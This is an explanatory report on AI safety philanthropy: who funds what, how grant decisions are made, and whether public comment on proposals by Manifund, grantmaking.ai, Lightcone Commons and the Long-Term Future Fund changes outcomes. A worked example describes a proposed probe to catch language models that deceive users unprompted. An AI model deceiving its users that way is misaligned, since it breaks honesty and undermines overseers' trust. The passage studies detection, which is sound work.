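# Does public technical scrutiny of AI safety proposals improve what gets funded?

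## How AI safety proposals get funded and what public scrutiny is

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. AI companies do some of it in-house. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy. A researcher or small nonprofit writes a proposal, and a foundation decides whether to fund it. Foundations have mostly made these decisions in private, but a few funders now publish the applications and let anyone comment before they pay out any money, on the theory that outside readers will notice faults that the applicant and the funder's staff missed. Evidence is needed to tell whether outsiders do notice such faults, and whether that changes which proposals get funded.

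Funding for AI safety has grown fast. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November), gave over $400 million. The guide discloses that Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder.

More money is probably coming. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. It is unclear how much of this will reach AI safety. Global health and animal charities also hope for a share, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their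 stock until spring 2027.

The table shows how much the main funders give to AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 70 |
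| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 1 |

The $1 billion figure for Coefficient may be too high. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion across all causes this year, about half of it to global health charities. That would leave roughly $1 billion for everything else it funds, including AI safety. Even if the true figure is much lower, Coefficient is still by far the largest funder on the list.

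Very few people decide where this money goes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 with programme leaders, advisers and adjacent roles. He had just left Coefficient after two and a half years as a grantmaker there, and he called the figure a low-confidence estimate that took him twenty minutes. The staff column in the bulletin adds up to more than 100, probably because it includes people who do not investigate grants. On Hazell's narrower count, a billion dollars a year comes to $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker.

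### How a private grant decision runs

Coefficient Giving says that most of its grants begin with its staff rather than an application. The staff member who will handle the grant, called the investigator, picks out a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation with them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues agree, the investigator asks what the work is, why it would matter, what obstacles the grantee expects and what different amounts of money would buy. This investigation usually takes one to three months and about twenty hours of the grantee's time, according to Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process*. Applicants who answer an open call for proposals may skip some of the early steps.

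Applicants have reason to oversell their plans, so grantmakers also ask former colleagues and neutral experts. In AI safety, grantmakers seldom judge a proposal by calculation. 80,000 Hours describes the judgment as "some combination of personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with your peers" and the record of similar grants. The investigator writes up the case, and managers and senior leaders discuss it and decide, often within two weeks and typically without hearing from the applicant again. Coefficient calls this step conditional approval, but over 99.5 percent of the grants that passed it went on to receive money, so outside criticism that arrives afterwards is too late to affect the decision.

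Reviewers have several chances to notice a flawed plan. Hazell says grantmakers do a good deal to fix proposals by giving feedback on an applicant's strategy, asking for a different budget, or making the second half of a grant conditional on milestones. Public comment can add only what the investigator, the experts and the senior staff have all missed.

Grantmakers very likely miss some things. Hazell warns people considering the job that it rewards breadth, that they won't go as deep as they might like, and that they will have to defer to others a lot. One call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. But limited staff time is also an argument against public comment, because staff have to read the comments and work out which ones are right.

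Coefficient used to be more open than it is now. Helen Toner, who ran the logistics of its grantmaking in the early years, wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that it published fairly detailed reasons for each grant, along with the risks it saw. According to an update to that piece, it no longer did so for every grant by March 2017. Even the early write-ups described grants the organisation was already making, so it was too late for readers to stop them. Manifund, and more recently grantmaking.ai and Lightcone Commons, have tried more open arrangements.

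### The dispute over formal criteria

Critics of the private system, some of them rejected applicants, complain that the major AI safety funders do not score proposals against written criteria. Government programmes and many ordinary foundations publish a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a panel of judges apply it. The nearest equivalents among AI safety funders are loose. Coefficient has listed what it looks for in AI governance proposals, such as track record and strategic judgment, but it weighs these holistically. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that mostly backs individuals and new projects, have scored applications from −5 to +5 without a rubric. Kim (2026) adds in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, based on conversations with grantmakers at major funders, that they do not seem to have a written high-level strategy to judge proposals against.

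The critics worry that funders who never write down what they value will drift towards whatever appeals to them, including work by people much like themselves. A malaria funder who drifted would eventually see the effect in infection rates. Nobody can measure how much a paper on AI governance lowered the risk of a catastrophe, so in AI safety the drift could continue unnoticed for years.

The funders' fullest answer is still *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017), which set out Coefficient's case for relying on trusted people over formal processes. Karnofsky argued that once criteria are explicit, applicants learn to write for them, and in a competitive field they soon have to. He also argued that formal processes are slow and rigid, and that averaging many reviewers' opinions excludes the strange, risky projects he thought philanthropy should back. He conceded that it is hard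 to pick the right people, and that those people may decide arbitrarily or favour their friends. As a check, Coefficient's leaders experimented with a "50/40/10" rule. They wanted to understand and be excited by at least half of a programme officer's grants, to see how another 40 percent might excite someone with more context, and to defer completely on the last 10 percent so long as the possible damage was manageable.

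This defence is a stronger argument against averaging opinions than against writing down criteria. A funder could publish its criteria, score every proposal and still overrule the score when it had a reason to. Publishing the criteria would also help outside critics, who now have to guess which objections a funder would care about.

Reviewers can score a proposal's methodology, or a funder can trust a good programme officer, without anyone noticing that an experiment lacks a control group. A willingness to take risks does not justify leaving one out. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, which the funder would find as promising as one certain to prevent 500. A grant's expected value is its chance of success multiplied by the value of success. A risky project can therefore be worth funding if success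 would be valuable enough, but an experiment whose result would mean nothing has an expected value of zero, however likely it is to succeed.

### Public technical scrutiny and design flaws

Public technical scrutiny is criticism of a proposal's methods, assumptions or safety, made where anyone can read it. This excludes confidential referee reports and non-technical public comments, such as an argument about a founder's salary below an online application.

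A design flaw is a fault in the plan that would make the result invalid, useless or harmful even if the team carried out the work well. The condition about good execution distinguishes a design flaw from two other complaints made in the same comment threads.

Three researchers ask for $200,000 to build a lie detector for language models. They will tell a model to answer half of a set of questions truthfully and to lie on the other half. They will record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the lies from the truthful answers. If the probe is right on 95 percent of the answers they held back from training, they will offer it to companies as a way to catch models that deceive their users.

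One reader comments that every lie in the data follows an instruction to lie. The probe could therefore reach 95 percent by detecting the instruction rather than the lie, and there would be no instruction to detect when a model deceives users unprompted. Because the flaw is in the design, a more skilled team running the same test would be no better able to interpret the result. The team could fix this by, for example, testing the probe on a bargaining game in which the model gains by bluffing but hasn't been told to bluff.

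A second reader points out that none of the three applicants has ever worked with activations. This doubt is about the team, so it would disappear if someone else ran the same plan. A third thinks the $200,000 should go to people drafting AI legislation, a disagreement about priorities that would remain even with a better team and a better experiment.

Kim observes that a single application now requires the applicant to diagnose what the field needs, design a project and offer to run it. Each of the three complaints concerns one of these tasks, though some criticisms could fit more than one. A missing control is a design flaw but may also be a sign of an inexperienced team, and "nobody will use this" could be about design or priorities. A workable rule is to go by the applicants' stated aim. If companies could not use the detector to catch deceptive models, the plan would not achieve its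 aim, and the fault is in the design. If they could, but the critic thinks that unimportant, the disagreement is about priorities.

Assessing the three complaints takes different kinds of knowledge. An outsider who understands probes can find the first problem, the design flaw, from the application alone, and other outsiders can check it. Judging the team takes references, which funders have and the public mostly lacks. Nothing in the application will settle the argument about legislation. Public scrutiny is therefore most likely to help with design flaws.

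### From a comment to a better grant

The comment about instructed lies can improve what gets funded only if several things happen. Someone who knows about probes has to read the proposal, and such people are usually busy with their own work. They have to find the flaw, which is harder in a long application than in a summary written to show it. They then have to point it out in public, even though they may meet the applicants at the next conference. The question has to stay open after the applicants reply, but an answer like "We are aware of this and will control for it" can end the discussion without giving anyone something to check. Finally, the funder has to read and understand the exchange, then refuse the grant, ask for a new design, or hold back half the money until the probe has passed the harder test.

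The chance that a flaw changes a decision is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it, so one very unlikely step makes the whole outcome unlikely. A platform could double its readership without changing any grants if the funder never reads the comments. The flaw must also be new to the funder. If a private referee has already raised it, a public comment may be right and still change nothing.

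Criticism can also be wrong, and it does harm when it influences funding decisions. Suppose a commenter confidently but falsely claims that probes never work on models of this size, and a busy grantmaker drops the project. Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or sit in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them. When time is that short, an unresolved objection could easily lead to a rejection, whether or not it is correct. This mistake would also be harder to spot later than funding a bad project, because a project that never starts produces no results to judge.

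Public criticism probably poses the greatest risk to unusual projects. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running on the side, with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It grew into MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. Sceptical commenters could have made a reasonable case against funding it. Funders choose such stories because they ended well, so they are little evidence of how often criticism would have stopped a valuable project, but they do show how much could be lost if it stopped one.

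### Three meanings of "improve"

Whether scrutiny improves funding depends on what counts as an improvement. It could mean that funders make fewer flawed grants. A funder can achieve this simply by refusing more proposals, so a drop in flawed grants means little unless someone also counts the good projects lost. Improvement could also mean that grants are better designed because applicants changed their plans in response to criticism. Someone could check this by comparing the plans from before and after the comments.

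The third meaning is that the research itself turns out better, so that its findings hold up, other people use them, and some risk is lower as a result. Donors presumably care most about this, but people seldom measure it, because results take years and nobody observes what a rejected project would have produced. Karnofsky thought it usually took a good deal of subjective judgment just to tell whether a grant was going well. Coefficient Giving doesn't ask grantees for formal written reports by default, though its investigators commonly check in about every six months. Its staff also forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track the results, mainly to calibrate their own judgment. One way to start measuring this kind of improvement would be to compare such forecasts and outcomes for projects that did and did not go through public comment.

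## How AI safety grant platforms put proposals before the public

Manifund, a small nonprofit, has published both AI safety proposals and the reasons for funding them since 2023, so there is some record of how public comment affects funding. It works through regrantors, who receive a budget from a donor and choose for themselves which projects to fund. The FTX Future Fund pioneered the model and gave away about $100 million in six months before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed in 2022. Manifund started with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, who each had between $50,000 and $400,000 to give.

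### How a Manifund grant works

An applicant can post a project on Manifund and wait for a donor or regrantor to fund it, much as on Kickstarter. At the launch, Manifund expected that more grants would begin with a conversation between a regrantor and a researcher. Either way, the project gets a public page where people can comment. The regrantor decides how much to give and writes an explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission before releasing the money. The page shows who gave, who received, how much and why.

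The staff check is not a technical review, so only the regrantor and any commenters examine the method. Commenters have little time. In 2023, Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025, it could get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. The steps Manifund describes don't require the regrantor to wait for comments or answer them. Applicants like this speed, and it is one of the main reasons to have regrantors, but a reader who needs a weekend to work through a proposal could easily be too late to influence the decision.

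Manifund's founder wrote in 2023 that, ideally, hardly any information about grants would be private. He put the chance of changing this approach within a year at perhaps 30 percent. Applicants with sensitive projects were to go to other funders.

The launch announcement drew a sharp public objection about who was choosing grants, which technical knowledge could not have settled. An anonymous commenter asked why the founder's partner, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker, had a $50,000 budget. The founder replied that the two of them (by then married) were building the site and needed experience using it, and he invited readers to judge the two grants she had recommended so far. Others suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 would teach her as much. He disagreed, because $10,000 pays for only a month or two of someone's work, but said she might pass part of her budget to another regrantor.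 After his explanation, the anonymous commenter found the arrangement "a bit more palatable".

The programme has grown since then. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 a grant. The page quotes the opening lines of regrantors' explanations for funding the largest recent projects. These are all favourable, since only regrantors who funded a project write one. A couple of them show where the regrantor's confidence came from. Joel Becker called his view of one research group "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", and Thomas Larsen had asked several people he trusted about another project. None of the quoted lines mentions a public critic.

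### Timaeus and the list of successes

Manifund's best example in favour of openness is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In August 2023 four regrantors gave its founders $143,000, their first research funding. Two of the four, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, wrote public comments in support, which Manifund thinks likely helped Timaeus raise a further $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. Manifund calculates that if its $143,000 had been a stake in a startup, it "would have grown 53x", to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost.

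Publicity plausibly helped Timaeus raise money. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, said that other funders could easily see who was backing the work and why, and that he was "pretty sure" this played a significant role in later fundraising. But those funders saw an endorsement. Nobody reports that a commenter found a fault in the research plan, or that Timaeus changed the plan in response. Hubinger and Kidd gave money as well as comments, so there is no way to tell how much their comments added to the effect of their money.

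Hubinger also had information that an outside reader lacked, because he had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson, a new member of Manifund's staff, reviewed some of its grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and counted this as the ideal use of regranting, because donors who trust Hubinger can benefit from what he knows privately. Richardson also thought Timaeus would probably have raised the later money anyway, though it might have lost several months at the start.

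The 53-fold return is a weak measure of the research for a related reason. It counts money from later funders, and if some of them gave because Hubinger had, their money isn't independent evidence that the science is good.

Manifund argues that giving is hits-based, so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". This is a fair argument for regranting as a whole, at least if one accepts how Manifund values a hit. When one success is worth the entire budget, donors needn't care much about the failures. But the argument doesn't work for the comments, because a list of successes leaves out most of the threads where a critic might have been right. To find out what the comments added, someone would also have to read the threads under failed projects and unfunded proposals, and check whether critics could tell these from the successes.

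Some of the successes also suggest that a flawed design matters less to this kind of funder than one might expect. Neuronpedia got $2,500 in 2023 for a game about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It later dropped the game and built research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. A commenter who correctly called the game useless could still have been wrong to oppose the grant. Manifund advises its regrantors to "fund people, not projects", which is probably good advice when giving a few thousand dollars to a promising person. It is much worse advice for a $200,000 experiment that has to produce a valid result.

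Manifund has also reviewed some less successful grants. Richardson picked out three that seemed poor fits for the programme, though a colleague added that they weren't necessarily bad uses of money. In one, Dan Hendrycks spent $250,000 of his regranting budget on a project at the organisation he runs. Another gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group whose leaders seemed inexperienced for how fast it was growing. The regrantor had raised that worry in his comments, and SaferAI had done so in its proposal, so outside critics weren't needed to spot it.

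The third comes closest to a design flaw. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark. Richardson feared that AI companies would use such benchmarks to train more capable models. If so, the project could do harm even if Epoch built it well. Public scrutiny should bring out this sort of objection before a project is funded, but the public proposal gave few details about the benchmark for confidentiality reasons. Outsiders couldn't have assessed the risk, and neither could Richardson, who wrote afterwards with the same information.

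### The grantmaking.ai round

In 2026 a new platform, grantmaking.ai, announced a $1 million round for projects that reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Grants would range from $5,000 to $50,000, and reviewers would award $900,000 of the total. As an incentive for outsiders to comment, the organisers set aside the other $100,000 for the best commenters, who would receive it as budgets to give to projects of their choice.

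Brooks (2026) wrote in April, in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, that all applications, reviews and funding decisions would be public. But when the round opened on June 29, applications were to be "mostly public", with certain sensitive details kept private. According to Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, applicants who posted by July 13 were guaranteed a priority review, and anyone could join the platform to comment on or endorse an application. Three reviewers would make decisions on a rolling basis, aiming to finish by July 28, and Manifund would pay out the money. Recipients had to publish brief quarterly progress updates, which could eventually help someone check the critics' predictions.

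All three reviewers were already Manifund regrantors: Kidd, who runs MATS; Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. Kidd and Abramovitch had been among the four who funded Timaeus. Leech told applicants that he was looking for, among other things, "critiques, critiques of critiques". The platform's first reviewers were well qualified, but they already belonged to the circle of people who judge proposals, which the platform was meant to widen.

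A round improves on Manifund's usual process because many proposals are open for comment at the same time and readers know roughly when decisions will come. But readers who began after the priority deadline had only fifteen days at most, and because decisions were rolling, some proposals could have received a decision well before then.

The announcement invited readers to share their thoughts and "help us pick out awesome projects", but it didn't define a top commenter, so the $100,000 could have rewarded several different things. One person might earn a budget by finding a missing control group, and another by praising a good project early, which is also useful to a funder but isn't scrutiny. A budget to give away appeals most to people who already want to be grantmakers. This was partly intentional, since Brooks hoped the platform would let people build a public record of good judgment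 and move on to regranting.

In April a reader asked the organisers how much they had thought about the downsides, and Brooks answered that negative comments might be a good signal but could harm people and projects. The team had not decided what to do, but was considering filtering comments with AI or showing negative ones only to verified funders. According to the June announcement, funders could get in touch for access to private comments by reviewers and other funders. At least some of the criticism was therefore hidden from the public, and presumably from applicants too, who would have had no chance to correct it.

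The reviewers could also see one another's scores. A commenter, Ethan Cole, suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately at first, then comparing it with their opinion after they had read the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for this round. Cole's suggestion would have guarded against herding, in which judges follow earlier opinions instead of their own reading. It would also have shown how far public discussion moved each reviewer and in which direction, which has not been measured anywhere else.

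A search in early December 2026 found no report of the round's results, no totals for applications, comments or grants, and no list of the commenters who won budgets. A report may exist somewhere less visible, such as on the platform itself. It would be useful because no other AI safety funder seems to have combined open proposals, open comments and a reward for commenting.

### Lightcone Commons and the S-process

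Lightcone Commons, which opened for applications in the summer of 2026, pays evaluators to critique proposals and keeps most of their arguments private. Oliver Habryka runs it as part of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong. Lightcone Commons expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Habryka chooses most of the evaluators, though funders can bring their own. Evaluators are supposed to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 each quarter.

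The platform adapts the S-process, a method the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used for years. Each evaluator ranks the projects in the order they would fund them, and says how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can also rank projects, and they can rank evaluators, in effect stating how much money they trust each one with. The software combines these rankings. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

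Suppose Alice has $2 million to allocate and Bob has $1 million, and both would fund the first $90,000 of a project. Alice pays $60,000 of that and Bob pays $30,000. Alice would fund the project up to $150,000, so she pays the last $60,000 alone. Then Bob notices that the experiment has no control group. He can't block the grant, because nobody on the platform has a veto. If he withdraws, Alice will pay the full $150,000 if she has enough left in her budget, and the project will get the same amount as before. Bob's criticism changes the outcome only if he convinces Alice, or convinces the funders to give her less to allocate.

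Argument between evaluators is important on Lightcone Commons, and the platform encourages it by letting them comment on each other's write-ups and record their debates. *The commons without the tragedy* promises funders access to these records so that they can judge whom to trust. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that funders route through them. They get no fee for finding a flaw, but funders may give a larger budget to an evaluator who finds enough of them.

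The public sees little of the review process on Lightcone Commons. The platform's *Apply for funding* explains that an application is visible by default to funders, evaluators and people with budgets for immediate grants, any of whom may show it to an outside expert. At its widest setting, an evaluation is visible to everyone on the platform except applicants. Funders may publish their grants, and evaluators may publish their rankings. The platform has announced what it funded in its first round, now over, but an outsider would need access to the debate to learn whether anyone noticed a flaw such as a missing control group.

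There is a good case for this arrangement. Evaluators may be franker when the applicant isn't reading, and a paid evaluator with 30 hours to spend is likelier than a volunteer to read a dull methods section. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 essay by someone who had just been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, casts doubt on whether paid evaluators do read that closely. The fund asked evaluators to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, which allows about 20 seconds per application. This evaluator thought they had read no application in full, and reported that evaluators often worked from AI summaries. The company that runs the process replied that evaluators divided up the closer reading and had to form opinions on only 50 applications. Even so, 50 applications in the advertised 30 hours would allow 36 minutes each, with no time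 left for meetings or the initial skim.

The same essay describes an objection that changed a recommendation. One evaluator's settings implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the essay's author objected, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. An evaluator who thought the passage might be about them said the original numbers made more sense in context. The objection came from a colleague inside the process and concerned how an evaluator had expressed a judgment, not a flaw in anyone's research.

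### The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 decisions

The Long-Term Future Fund has usually published its reasoning after making its decisions. The most thorough example is still its April 2019 round, when it recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150. Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, explained many of them at length, including his doubts. Readers left more than 180 comments. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, still had to run its final checks and pay the grants, so an objection could in principle have stopped one.

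A $28,000 grant to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-written novel about scientific thinking, to students at mathematical olympiads drew some of the strongest criticism. One critic argued that the fund had no good evidence for the plan. The critic said that cheaper books covered effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, more directly if the aim was to interest students in it, and that olympiad medallists needed the least help if the aim was to teach reasoning. The critic was also troubled that the organisers had promised the books before they had the money. Others worried that the grant would look bad. Habryka answered that the olympiads' own organisers had read the novel and were keen to hand it out, and that the books would go out without much connection to effective altruism. This addressed part of the worry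 about reputation but did little to settle the main question, which was whether the novel would change what the students went on to do.

Habryka had explained that he sometimes turned down a plan that looked good because he had no way to judge the applicant without spending time he didn't have. Critics said that this favoured people the fund's managers already knew, and one suggested judging proposals blind. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up, though recommendations from people he trusted did matter a lot. He estimated that vetting every stranger properly would have taken another 250 to 500 hours, and the managers were volunteers with other jobs. One critic thought, probably rightly, that it was reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to give away nearly a million dollars, but this could not help that round.

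Commenters also asked why the fund was giving unrestricted money to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, when Habryka's own write-up listed serious concerns about its future. They suggested a smaller grant or one with conditions. Habryka generally opposed conditions. He said that things that look easy to change from outside are often hard to change for good reasons, and that conditions give a grantee an incentive to do the minimum and hide the rest. He preferred to give the money without conditions and say what would affect the next grant. This position is reasonable, but it rules out one of the main ways criticism could improve a grant that is otherwise worth making.

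Some of the most technical criticism in the write-ups came from the fund itself. It funded a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are ways to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought such work very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment, and other researchers had told him the same. He recommended the grant anyway, because he admired the student's approach to research and because people he trusted were excited about it. An outside critic who made the same point would have been repeating an objection he already knew and had decided was not enough to reject the grant.

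The discussion did correct a few errors. Habryka had estimated that each grant cost about $2,000 in overhead. Commenters questioned the method and found mistakes in the arithmetic, and he agreed to revise the figure. He had also published, with permission, his feedback to the founder of a hostel that offered free lodging to people working on effective altruism projects. One concern was that the hostel had been too eager for press coverage. After the founder explained that reporters had turned up uninvited and that he had since refused about twenty media requests, Habryka thought his point was "mostly false".

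One reader who read all the comments counted four grants, worth $138,000, that several people still had unresolved concerns about. No record turned up of the fund withdrawing, shrinking or redesigning any of them because of the discussion. Habryka expected one or two grants to fall through for logistical reasons, so a grant's failure to go ahead wouldn't by itself show that criticism had stopped it.

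The Long-Term Future Fund has found it hard to stay so open. Its report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, covers 327 grants, and 52 grantees had asked to be left out of the public write-ups. More recently, the fund published nine examples of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, fictionalised to protect the applicants. The examples give donors an idea of what extra money would fund, but readers have little reason to look for design flaws in them because the projects aren't real.

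### Grants that changed after a public comment

AI safety proposals have drawn plenty of public comments, including quite a few sensible objections. But a search of the platforms described here and elsewhere found no documented case of a public comment changing the design of an AI safety grant, reducing its size or stopping it.

Publicity has also increased funding for some proposals. Timaeus is the largest example, if Manifund is right about the comments. A smaller one is Leech's survey of AI safety research, which got $9,000 from two regrantors in 2024. A grantmaker at Coefficient then learned about it from a forum post by Manifund and added $5,000, according to Richardson, and other donors gave $12,000.

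Public comments have also changed the platforms themselves. When a researcher asked grantmaking.ai to let people submit more than one application, the site added the feature within twelve hours. After the essay about the Survival and Flourishing Fund said that the fund's software kept deleting evaluators' notes, the company behind the software checked its logs, found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had been cut short, and offered to restore them. Like the faulty arithmetic in 2019, these problems took anyone only minutes to confirm and almost no effort to fix. Flaws in an experiment are harder to confirm, and fixing them means an applicant loses money or has to redo a plan.

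Finding no cases where criticism changed a grant or a proposal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such cases are hard to detect. Manifund's index lists only the grants that went ahead, so it doesn't show when a regrantor reads a damaging comment and quietly gives the money to someone else. An applicant may also rewrite a weak section after a critic points it out, and readers can't see the improvement unless somebody has kept the old version. There could be dozens of such cases. But funders readily publicise their successes and have good reason to publicise these cases too, and so far the stories they tell are about endorsement.

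Nobody seems to have a good list of the failures either. In November 2026, four years after the Future Fund's programme ended, Young asked LessWrong readers to name its most harmful grants and to say what Lightcone Commons could do better (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, 2026). Young wanted a way for people to report concerns about projects but didn't know how to build one without a chilling effect. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, repeated his earlier suggestion of an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and give verdicts.

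## Who comments and who stays silent

Public comments may have changed few AI safety grants because few qualified people write them. Journals and conferences have invited outside comments for about twenty years, and some have counted them. These venues mostly dealt with finished papers, which give a critic more to check than a proposal does. But a comment on a proposal can still change the work, which might motivate some readers to write one.

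### Comment rates at journals and conferences

*Nature* ran the best-known trial of open peer review in 2006. While its chosen referees reviewed a paper in the usual way, the authors could have the manuscript posted online. Anyone could read it, but only scientists at a research institution could comment, and they had to give their names, according to Science News' *Peer Review under the Microscope*. The journal sent out 1,369 papers for review during the trial, and authors agreed to take part with only 71 of them, according to Science Surf's *Open peer review failed*. Those 71 papers drew 92 technical comments in about four months, and 33 got none.

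The trial drew many readers but few comments. Research Information's *Scientists are reluctant to join in with open peer review* gives an average of 5,600 page views a week, which works out to roughly one comment per thousand views. The editors did not generally find the comments very useful. They counted only four that raised major points in line with those of the invited reviewers. If that means the four agreed with the reviewers, even these added little that was new.

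In a 2015 trial, the *British Journal of Surgery* put 110 manuscripts on an online review forum. Only 44 of them received a review, according to *A prospective study on an innovative online forum for peer reviewing*. Fifty-nine people wrote a total of 100 reviews. At least half of them wrote only one, while one person wrote 15. Fewer reviews arrived as the trial went on.

PubMed Commons did worse. From 2013 it let researchers comment on any article in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, if they had publications of their own and used their real names. By early 2018 they had commented on 6,000 of the 28 million articles, and the National Institutes of Health decided that so little use did not justify further investment (NCBI, *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued*, 2018). The comparison with the whole index is a little unfair, since it goes back decades and few people still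 read most of the old articles. But the agency had also found usage low in 2015 and had given the site more time. PubPeer, a discussion site launched in 2012, had about 54,000 comments (Jefferson and Doshi, *RIP PubMed commons*, 2018). PubPeer allows anonymous comments and asks for no credentials, and either difference could explain why more people used it.

The most encouraging figures come from *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, which since 2001 has posted manuscripts for eight weeks of public discussion. Its referees post their reports there, and other scientists can add signed comments. Pöschl, who helped found the journal, reports in *Multi-Stage Open Peer Review* (2012) that about one paper in five gets a comment from someone the journal didn't ask. That is about ten times the rate at journals that open comments only after peer review. *Nature* had a higher rate, with comments on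 38 of 71 papers, in a trial that people remember as a failure. But its authors had volunteered, and papers that get past its editors probably interest more readers than most.

Pöschl also argues that the prospect of public criticism deters authors from submitting careless work, which could happen even if few people commented. The journal rejected about 15 percent of submissions, compared with about 50 percent at similar journals. This is weak evidence of better submissions, because the journal screens manuscripts before posting them and its policy is to favour publication in cases of doubt.

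ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, is closer to AI safety. It publishes every submission, including those it later rejects, and anyone can comment, anonymously if they like. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in such conferences. About 30 percent of the authors among them said that commenters other than the official reviewers had helped them improve a paper. In 2013, when ICLR first used its open system, about 60 percent agreed with a similar statement. The 2025 survey didn't count comments, though a few respondents wrote that they rarely saw any. ICLR was a small meeting in 2013, but it reported 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, so readers now have thousands of papers to choose from.

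### Crowded threads and empty ones

Comments also cluster on controversial papers. At *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, a controversial paper can draw 30 or more, while uncontroversial ones usually get comments only from the referees. Pöschl doesn't mind this, and asks why scientists would spend time commenting on a paper they find interesting but not controversial. That is a fair answer for a journal whose editors find referees for every paper, but a grant platform that relies on volunteers has nobody to read the dull proposals.

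The amount of controversy a proposal attracts is a poor indicator of whether its design is flawed. Anyone could have an opinion about the Long-Term Future Fund's plan to give olympiad students a novel. An experiment on a model's activations isn't controversial, and far fewer people would notice if it lacked a control group.

Proposals for small grants are probably the most likely to go unread. Suppose one proposal in ten has a fatal design flaw, and a careful reader finds it half the time. If the funder always listens, reading a $15,000 proposal, about the average size of a Manifund regrant, saves $750 on average, and reading a $200,000 proposal saves $10,000. These odds are invented, but at any given odds the saving grows in proportion to the grant, while reading time grows much more slowly. Volunteers who read proposals for a platform that makes grants of $5,000 to $50,000, such as grantmaking.ai,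 therefore save less per hour than they would by reading proposals for larger grants. Their reading is worth more if small grants lead to big ones, as happened with Timaeus.

An empty comment thread is hard to interpret. Ten specialists may have read the proposal and found nothing wrong with it, or nobody may have opened it. A funder shouldn't take silence for approval unless the platform records who has read the proposal and how closely.

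### Why qualified readers keep quiet

Lack of time is probably the most common reason for not commenting. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November. Many of the people who could judge a technical AI safety proposal presumably review for such conferences too, and those reviews are assigned and have deadlines, so a stranger's grant application has to wait. *Guidelines for open peer review implementation* suggests asking likely commenters directly, because a general invitation often attracts few people.

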